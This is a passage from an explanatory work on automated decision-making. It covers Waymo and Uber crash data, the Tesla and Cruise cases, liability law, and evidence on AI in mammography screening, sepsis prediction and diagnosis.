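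But the agreement is partly a coincidence, because the two human benchmarks differ. IIHS puts the human injury rate at 1.33 per million miles in Phoenix and 1.73 in Los Angeles. Multiplying by 1.47 to account for unreported crashes gives 1.96 and 2.54, almost exactly Waymo's benchmarks. In San Francisco, the same adjustment raises the rate from 1.27 to only 1.87, whereas Waymo uses 6.71. Most of the remaining gap is probably due to geography, since IIHS averaged over an urban area that includes Oakland and other nearby places, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues also warn of possible errors in the official mileage for San Francisco.

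San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 58 serious crashes that Waymo's benchmark predicts. If the San Francisco benchmark for serious crashes were too high by the same factor of 3.6, the prediction for all five areas would fall from 58 to about 34. Waymo's three crashes would still be 91 per cent fewer than that. The choice of benchmark therefore considerably changes the size of Waymo's advantage in San Francisco, but hardly affects the conclusion that it has one.

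### Empty cars, slow streets and drunk drivers

A human-driven car always contains at least one person who can get hurt, but a robotaxi on its way to a customer may be empty. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS count, 31 were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), which covers automated vehicles from all companies, finds a similar share of empty cars in driverless crashes, 52 per cent. Among the more severe crashes, 28 per cent of the driverless ones injured somebody, compared with 66 per cent of the human ones. When Jang looked only at driverless cars with someone inside, the figure rose to 44 per cent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap.

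Empty cars account for much less of the gap in crash rates. In the IIHS data, 21 of the 64 crashes caused a known or possible injury, 15 of them among the 33 occupied cars. If the empty cars' crashes had caused injuries just as often, the total would have been about 29, still 66 per cent below the human rate. Airbag data provide another check because, as Waymo points out, airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car. The rate of crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle was 82 per cent below the benchmark. Having no one in the car is also a real safety benefit, provided that robotaxis don't add too much traffic. If their injury rate is 18 per cent of the human rate, they would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injuries rose.

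Differences in speed limit are harder to adjust for. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that IIHS counted happened where the limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human crashes. Neither IIHS nor Waymo can correct for this difference directly, because nobody publishes mileage by speed limit. Weighting by area helps a little, since dense districts tend to have slow streets, but people driving through the same district may keep to the faster main roads. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that it has mapped in advance. The result therefore applies to those roads, and the cars would need separate testing in a town with snow or unmapped lanes.

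The figures for both Waymo and human drivers also exclude freeways, because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. Its early experience there has been mixed. In October 2025 a routing error sent a car that wasn't ready for freeways onto Highway 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a traffic lane. After two minutes an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Nothing touched the Waymo, so under Waymo's rules the crash would not have counted even on an ordinary street. Police records also leave out uninvolved vehicles, but a car that stops in strange places may cause more crashes of this kind than a person does. In June 2026 the company recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past closed ramps into construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of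 driving in construction zones*).

Another worry is that Waymo itself supplies the mileage, even in the IIHS study. No national rule requires companies to publish their mileage, and other companies don't, so nobody can calculate a comparable crash rate for them. But Waymo's true mileage would have to be under 16 million miles, instead of 50 million, to erase the 68 per cent advantage, and an error of that size seems very unlikely.

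Jang compares the mix of crash types for automated vehicles and human drivers, which requires no mileage data. Crashes with no other road user, such as hitting a pole, made up a smaller share of automated vehicles' crashes, at 19 to 56 per cent of the human share. Left turns across oncoming traffic were also underrepresented, though that finding depends more on how accurately a language model classified the crash reports. In the more severe rear-end crashes, automated vehicles were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle, whereas the two are equally common for human drivers.

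Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers ran into robotaxis 40 per cent less often per mile than they ran into each other, although the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. If robotaxis provoked these collisions by braking hard, the rate should be higher than it is between human drivers.

The companies' control over the crash descriptions is a more serious weakness. Jang had the language model decide from the text alone which vehicle struck the other. The model identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle struck the other. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but IIHS and Understanding AI both relied on the same kind of text. IIHS's percentages imply some police involvement in about 180 of the 736 crashes, somewhat more than the 159 it counted. Raising Waymo's 64 crashes in proportion would leave its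 crash rate 64 per cent below the human rate.

The human average also includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, making the same point. Robotaxis that are safer than the average driver may therefore not be safer than a sober, attentive one. No one can calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers, because no one knows how many miles they drive. If excluding the bad drivers halved the human rate, Waymo would still have about a third as many injury crashes as the remaining drivers by its own benchmark, but its advantage in the IIHS count would shrink from 68 to 37 per cent.

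Waymo's cars are newer than most, but this explains little of their lower rate of insurance claims. Jang (2026) reports in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* that Waymo had two bodily injury claims in 25.3 million miles, a rate 92 per cent below that of the general population of vehicles and 90 per cent below that of the newest ones. Which human drivers to compare robotaxis with depends on the decision. A city deciding whether to admit robotaxis should compare them with the drivers it has, including drunk ones. Someone choosing between a robotaxi and a human taxi needs the crash rate of taxi drivers, for which there are no adequate public data.

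### Too few miles to count deaths

The human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. At that rate, they would have had about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths. It says it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

At least three fatal crashes have involved a Waymo. *Waymo Crash Data*, a tally of federal reports by the law firm DiMarco | Araujo | Montevideo, lists one death in early 2025. In September 2025, according to Understanding AI, a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car was turning into a car park. The impact threw the rider in front of another vehicle, and the rider died in hospital. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and threw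 him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

Only the two crashes in 2025 fall within the 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's true rate equalled the human one, it would have had two or fewer fatal crashes about 6 per cent of the time. The interval on a count of two runs from 0.2 to 7.2, which includes the six expected at the human rate. The evidence therefore suggests fewer deaths but is not conclusive. If the pattern continued over twice the distance, Waymo would have four fatal crashes, compared with twelve expected at the human rate, and the probability of so few by chance would be below 1 per cent. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo (2026) reported in March, the fleet would reach that distance in the autumn of 2027, or sooner if it grows.

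Waymo has also rerun real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but the company designed the test, and a simulation of crashes that people caused can't reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

### Passing stopped school buses

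American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, past the children getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the regulator learned of this from the media and opened an investigation in October. Because Waymo was driving about two million miles a week at the time, NHTSA judged that there had very probably been other cases.

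The Austin school district documented 19 incidents involving Waymo cars, including one in which a car went past "while the student was still in the road", according to a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop operating its cars during school pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo identified the cause in October, sent out a correction between 5 and 17 November, and agreed in December to a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles.

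NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August. Waymo had designed its software to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and this feature had caused no such trouble until the release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. A car waiting for a school bus could then calculate that it was in the bus's way and should move on. The cars had detected the bus and begun to yield to it. The error arose between prediction and planning, where the reasonable rule against blocking a bus overrode the more important rule to wait for it.

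Every driverless car in the fleet received the faulty release. A careless human driver endangers the children at one bus stop, whereas this fault was in more than 3,000 cars. Waymo corrected all of them within two weeks, which would be impossible with thousands of human drivers. Accountability was also simpler than in the disputes over credit scores and job applications, because Waymo had written the software and owned every affected car.

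The correction didn't end the problem. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, while the district reported five more incidents in November. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update, but that doesn't explain later incidents. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote agent the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Human review is usually meant to catch the machine's errors, but here the person made the error and the car acted on it. The NTSB adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop.

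On 9 November 2026 the NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus safety violations under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the recall fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

None of this appears in Waymo's crash rates, because the recall filing lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Even a fault that did cause crashes might not show up in the rates for a while. Jang notes that each software release changes risk abruptly, whereas risk in a human population changes slowly, yet Waymo's figures combine every release since it began. The faulty release was in wide use for about eight weeks, or about 16 million miles at two million a week. At Waymo's usual rate, 0.2 serious crashes would be expected over that distance.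 If the release had been ten times as dangerous as usual, the expected number would still have been below two.

The public evidence doesn't show whether people are better or worse than Waymo's cars at stopping for school buses. Waymo's safety chief told a local news station that its cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (quoted in Education Week, 2026). If that means 2,000 a week, the 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta over a 14-week autumn amount to fewer than one per thousand encounters. But those violations are only the ones that two school districts caught, many probably through cameras on the buses, while the encounters are from across the whole country. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses. If Waymo published that rate alongside its own cars' rate, both per encounter, the two could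 be compared in the same way the company already compares crash rates.

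## Automated cars that still need a human to watch

Unlike Waymo's taxis, most cars that can steer themselves depend on a person in the driver's seat to take over when the software fails. That person is usually an employee called a safety driver in a test car, or whoever is driving in a Tesla using Autopilot. Developers can put software with known weaknesses on public roads because this person is supposed to make up for them.

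That arrangement failed on the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) describes her death as the first involving an autonomous test vehicle. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental software, and Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat.

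### The last six seconds in Tempe

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's own data. The car was traveling at about 44 miles per hour, and Herzberg was crossing from its left, away from any crosswalk. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
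|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

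The software predicted an object's path from its label and earlier positions. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would stay in that lane, and that an unknown object would stay still. Each time Herzberg's label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It therefore tracked her for more than four seconds without detecting that she was walking towards the car's lane.

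The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Even that label might not have helped, because Uber had not programmed the software to account for people crossing between crosswalks. It could predict such a crossing only from the movement of someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian. Uber trained its safety drivers to look out for jaywalkers, so it knew people cross this way.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to take over, but the car did not alert her during it. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if braking at up to 7 metres per second squared could still prevent the collision.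 Braking that hard could not prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. It hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

A rough calculation shows how much that rule mattered. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was moving at 19.3 metres per second, with about 22 metres left. Stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of v²/2d, or about 8.4 metres per second squared. Uber's limit was lower than that, but the police calculated that the car could manage 9 on that road. Braking at Uber's limit would have reduced the impact speed to under 20 miles per hour. These figures are optimistic, because brakes need a moment to take hold and Uber also restricted how quickly the braking could build up.

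The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking would probably have done better, but Uber had disabled it whenever Uber's own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system active and 20 variations in how Herzberg walked, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 of the simulations and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

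Uber had in effect accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms, and relied on Vasquez to catch the misses. She looked down six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked after the car had hit Herzberg. While the car was moving on public roads that night, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds continuously. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout. Her lawyers later said that this phone was on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging program on a second phone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

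### One prosecution

Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to nearby Yavapai County. Its county attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, in a short letter that gave no reasons. It recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

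The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also listed several failings by Uber. The company had no dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, partly to run more cars. Cameras in the cars filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Even so, in less than a year they had caught 18 safety drivers breaking the ban on phones.

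In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names the position Vasquez was in. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it, and so protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who misread what was happening. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion, and many mentioned only further down, if at all, that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

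Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a software error made the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, give patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer took the blame. Elish points out that the technicians couldn't have known the machine was malfunctioning, and that investigators had worked for months before the public heard about the problem. In Tempe, the police chief suggested within days that Uber would probably not be at fault.

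The term fits Vasquez only in part. She had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and enough time to react, and she chose to watch a screen. But she didn't decide to disable the Volvo's brakes, suppress the alert or send drivers out alone. She seems to deserve some blame, but prosecuting only her is harder to justify.

### Why people watch reliable machines badly

Uber's plan required Vasquez to watch the road with her hands hovering above the wheel while the car drove itself around a loop she had already completed 73 times. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained why such a job goes wrong. She was writing about chemical plants and flight decks, where engineers automated whatever they could and left the remaining tasks to an operator, usually including watching the automation and taking over when it failed.

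Experiments on vigilance showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Bainbridge concluded that people cannot reliably watch for rare faults, so an alarm has to detect them, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this problem, because they can copy numbers without taking them in. Operators' skills also fade without practice, yet they have to take over when something unusual has happened and they need more skill than normal.

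Researchers call the resulting lack of attention automation complacency. The NTSB cites evidence that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail, so improving the software can make the driver worse at supervising it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver must step in to prevent a crash once every 100 hours and fails to do so one time in 20, which gives one crash every 2,000 hours. If the developer makes the software five times as reliable, but the driver relaxes and now fails half the time, crashes become twice as common, at one every 1,000 hours. If the driver had to step in only once every 10,000 hours, the same inattention would lead to one crash every 20,000 hours. The most dangerous software may therefore be reliable enough for its driver to relax but not reliable enough to drive unsupervised.

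Complacency doesn't fully explain Vasquez's behaviour. Her longest look away came about 15 minutes into the drive, well inside the half hour, and streaming a show is partly deliberate. But a company that employs hundreds of people to do a dull job should expect some of them to look for entertainment. Uber had relied on a written phone policy and three weeks of training. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of ‘human factors’* that training and procedures can also be ironic in Bainbridge's sense, adding to the problem they are meant to solve. According to Elish, Waymo, while still a Google project, gave up on having a person take over in difficult moments after deciding that it could not reasonably make this work.

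### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury in Miami was more willing to hold a company responsible. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* notes that Autopilot had detected the stop sign and the parked vehicle.

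McGee admitted he was wrong to let his phone distract him, and settled separately with the victims. Tesla refused an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025), and said its technology had nothing to do with the crash. It pointed out that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its own speed. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust the system too much, partly by naming it Autopilot.

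凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the jury put 33 per cent of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. The jury valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million, and ordered Tesla alone to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, the jury thought the design and rollout of Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive. This is close to Bainbridge's argument, except that here the inattentive person was a customer and the company had no authority to supervise him.

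Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit is pending. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing the company makes no sense when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But a company's conduct can deserve punishment even if it caused less than half of the harm. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) has a more substantial worry, that the verdict would require carmakers to fit safety features that are not standard in the industry.

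Three state attorneys general want the court to cancel the award or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Three times the full $129 million in compensation is far more than the jury awarded in punitive damages, so the limit would lower them only if the court counted just Tesla's share of the compensation. The cap would then be $128 million.

The case shows that a jury can divide the blame, but few cases reach one. Tesla settled a lawsuit over a pedestrian killed in Arizona by a car using its Full Self-Driving software (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*). It settled another over a car on Autopilot that hit a parked fire truck (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). A settlement pays the family without determining how much of the crash was the software's fault.

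### What Cruise left out

How blame is divided also depends on who holds the evidence. The plaintiffs in Benavides accused Tesla of hiding or losing data from the seconds before the crash. Their own expert recovered the data, and Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. When a car has no driver at all, its operator may be the only party that knows what happened.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped, then pulled over towards the kerb with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Engineers hired by Cruise found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which it was designed to move out of traffic.

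Cruise met regulators the next day. A review it commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that staff had meant to play the full video instead of describing what happened. Connection problems probably prevented some officials from seeing all of it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to the federal regulator.

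California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. It later paid $112,500 to a state regulator, $1.5 million to the federal one, and $500,000 after admitting to prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

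The fines came to about $2.1 million, trivial next to the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. California could revoke them because it required permits, whereas Texas, where Cruise also operated, did not require them then. Cruise might well have survived the crash itself, since a human driver had started it and the software fault could be fixed.

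### Liability when nobody is driving

No federal law in the United States settles who pays when a driverless car injures someone. Victims rely on state law, which generally lets them claim either that the company operated its cars negligently or that the car was a defective product. For a design defect, many states require proof that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm, which can mean paying experts to examine the software. Someone hit by a human driver only has to show that the driver was careless. The law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman have proposed closing this gap by holding a "computer driver" to the same duty of care as a human driver and making the manufacturer pay for the computer driver's negligence.

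Traffic offences are a separate problem, because most traffic laws assume a driver. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn and had no driver to ticket. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets officers send a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer instead. Texas treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator under traffic law. Criminal liability for a death is less settled, since prosecutors would have to prove that a company, or someone in it, was reckless or criminally negligent.

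Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while lawfully driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault. The victim has to show that the car caused the accident, but doesn't have to find a defect in its software. The insurer can pay less if the victim was partly to blame.

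The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires each authorised vehicle to have a company that answers for how it drives. A vehicle with nobody on board to take over also needs a licensed operator. The government must set safety principles that aim to make these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a stricter benchmark than the average driver used in most crash comparisons. Withholding safety information from the regulator, as Cruise did, can be a crime, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. The government plans to bring the whole act into force in the second half of 2027.

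Some authorised cars will still have a person in the driver's seat, whom the act calls the user-in-charge. While the car drives itself, that person can't be prosecuted for how it drives and doesn't have to watch the road. If the car asks the person to take over, this immunity ends after a set period, so a distracted or sleepy user could still face Bainbridge's problem. Drivers of cars without authorisation, including those using assistance systems like Autopilot, remain responsible throughout. But the act makes it an offence to market such a system in a way likely to make people think the car can drive itself.

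## Reading scans and diagnosing patients

In medicine, the person supervising the machine is usually a doctor, who has more time to react than a driver and can also examine the patient. The strongest evidence that this kind of supervision can work comes from breast screening in Sweden, which regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, as European guidelines recommend. Radiologists are scarce, so replacing many of the second readings with software would save a lot of work, as long as screening didn't miss more cancers.

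### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested this on women screened between April 2021 and December 2022. It randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading or to reading with Transpara, a commercial program that gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

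One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. On scans that scored 8 or higher, the program also marked suspicious areas, and radiologists had instructions to read the scan themselves before displaying the marks. For roughly the top 1 per cent of scores, they were to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. A radiologist always decided whether to recall a woman, but for about 92 per cent of the women in the AI group, the program alone determined that the scan would not get a routine second reading.

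| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Precision | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers, with almost no change in false alarms. They also seem to have kept their own judgement, since they recalled only 39 per cent of the women even in the top-risk group.

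The trial's main test, shown in the last row of the table, was the rate of interval cancers. These appear after a clear mammogram and before the next one, and are often cancers that the screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial set out to show that AI-supported reading was at most 20 per cent worse on this measure. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers with AI to 18 per cent more, so the trial narrowly met this goal. Chance could easily explain the difference between 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases".

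Gommers and colleagues also report that the miss rate fell from 26.2 to 19.5 per cent. This comparison needs care because they calculate the rate from the cancers that came to light. The AI group had 420 of these (338 + 82) and the other group had 355, although two random groups of this size should have had nearly the same number of cancers. Chance may account for part of the gap. The rest are cancers that would otherwise have surfaced later, which screening is meant to catch early, or that would never have caused harm. Finding and treating a harmless cancer is called overdiagnosis.

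The types of tumour are fairly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive, and the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase. But Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion* that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. If AI mostly finds dangerous cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer advanced cancers at the next round of screening. Many Swedish regions have already begun to adopt the method.

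### What stored scans can't show

Developers usually test such software first on stored scans, counting how many known cancers it flags. That measures the program alone, but in a clinic the result also depends on how radiologists use its score. They may relax when the score is low, or recall too many women when it is high. MASAI's designers wanted the score to make radiologists more alert to cancer in high-risk scans and less ready to recall women with low-risk ones. Testing whether it does requires radiologists who are making real decisions.

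The records for stored scans are also incomplete. They include a cancer only if somebody eventually found it, so when a program correctly detects one that nobody found, it is counted as a false alarm.

Test collections often contain a far higher proportion of cancers than a normal screening population, which inflates precision. A reader who catches 80 per cent of cancers and wrongly recalls 1.5 per cent of healthy women has a precision of about 30 per cent if eight women in 1,000 have cancer, but 98 per cent if half the women do.

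A hospital could avoid some of these problems by comparing its results before and after it installed the software, but its patients, staff or equipment might have changed in the meantime. With random assignment, the two groups differ only in the reading method and by chance. MASAI then followed the women for two years, which revealed cancers that each method had missed.

The trial supports the kind of delegation it tested more clearly than other kinds. Two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, fitted AI into the reading process differently and found only 4 to 5 per cent more cancers than double reading. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the software and how radiologists used it may explain the difference. MASAI used one program, one make of mammography machine and 16 radiologists, nearly all with more than five years' experience.

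### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of hospitals adopted a sepsis prediction model on much weaker evidence. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive it if treatment starts early. More than half of American hospitals use medical records software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released the sepsis model, which scores every patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

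Epic reported an AUC, or area under the curve, of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Wong, Otles and colleagues checked Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

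Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67 per cent. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only 843, or 12 per cent, involved sepsis. Doctors were also catching most cases without it, and the model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from how Epic had defined the outcome. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the company identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, partly from signs that they had already recognised it. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later test on 77,000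 patients. Over the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87 per cent of the time. That fell to 62 per cent when the test used only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 per cent, barely better than chance, when it used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

A model can also perform worse at a new hospital because its weights reflect the patients and habits of the hospitals that supplied its training data. Suppose doctors at one hospital order a certain blood test only when they suspect sepsis, so the model gives an order for that test a large weight. At a second hospital that orders the test for everyone in the emergency department, the same weight will produce many false alarms. Sicker patients can also make a model perform worse, perhaps because their other illnesses resemble sepsis. Across nine hospitals, Epic's sepsis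 model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It had begun work in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan results appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The new version uses an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had retrained it. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it stayed at 0.80 or above when they counted only scores from before clinicians had recognised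 the sepsis.

This is a large improvement, but the four systems needed very different thresholds. To catch 60 per cent of cases, one system had to set its alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. Precision at those settings was between 13 and 26 per cent. The test also left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. In Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42 per cent of cases there instead of 60.

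Even the AUC depends on what researchers count. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version without local retraining. The AUC was 0.86 when they judged each hospital stay by its highest relevant score, but 0.62 when they judged individual predictions, which is closer to what a nurse experiences. By that measure there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, a common remedy, reduced the AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later warnings that mattered. The AUC also depends on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) got AUCs between 0.85 and 0.94 for the same model and patients using three accepted definitions.

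None of these studies shows whether the new version saves lives. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still ran the original.

### Doctors with a language model

A sepsis score only helps detect sepsis, whereas a language model can suggest a diagnosis for almost any patient. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, then a leading model. Graders who didn't know which doctors had used GPT-4 gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and sensible next steps. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 on its own scored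 92 per cent.

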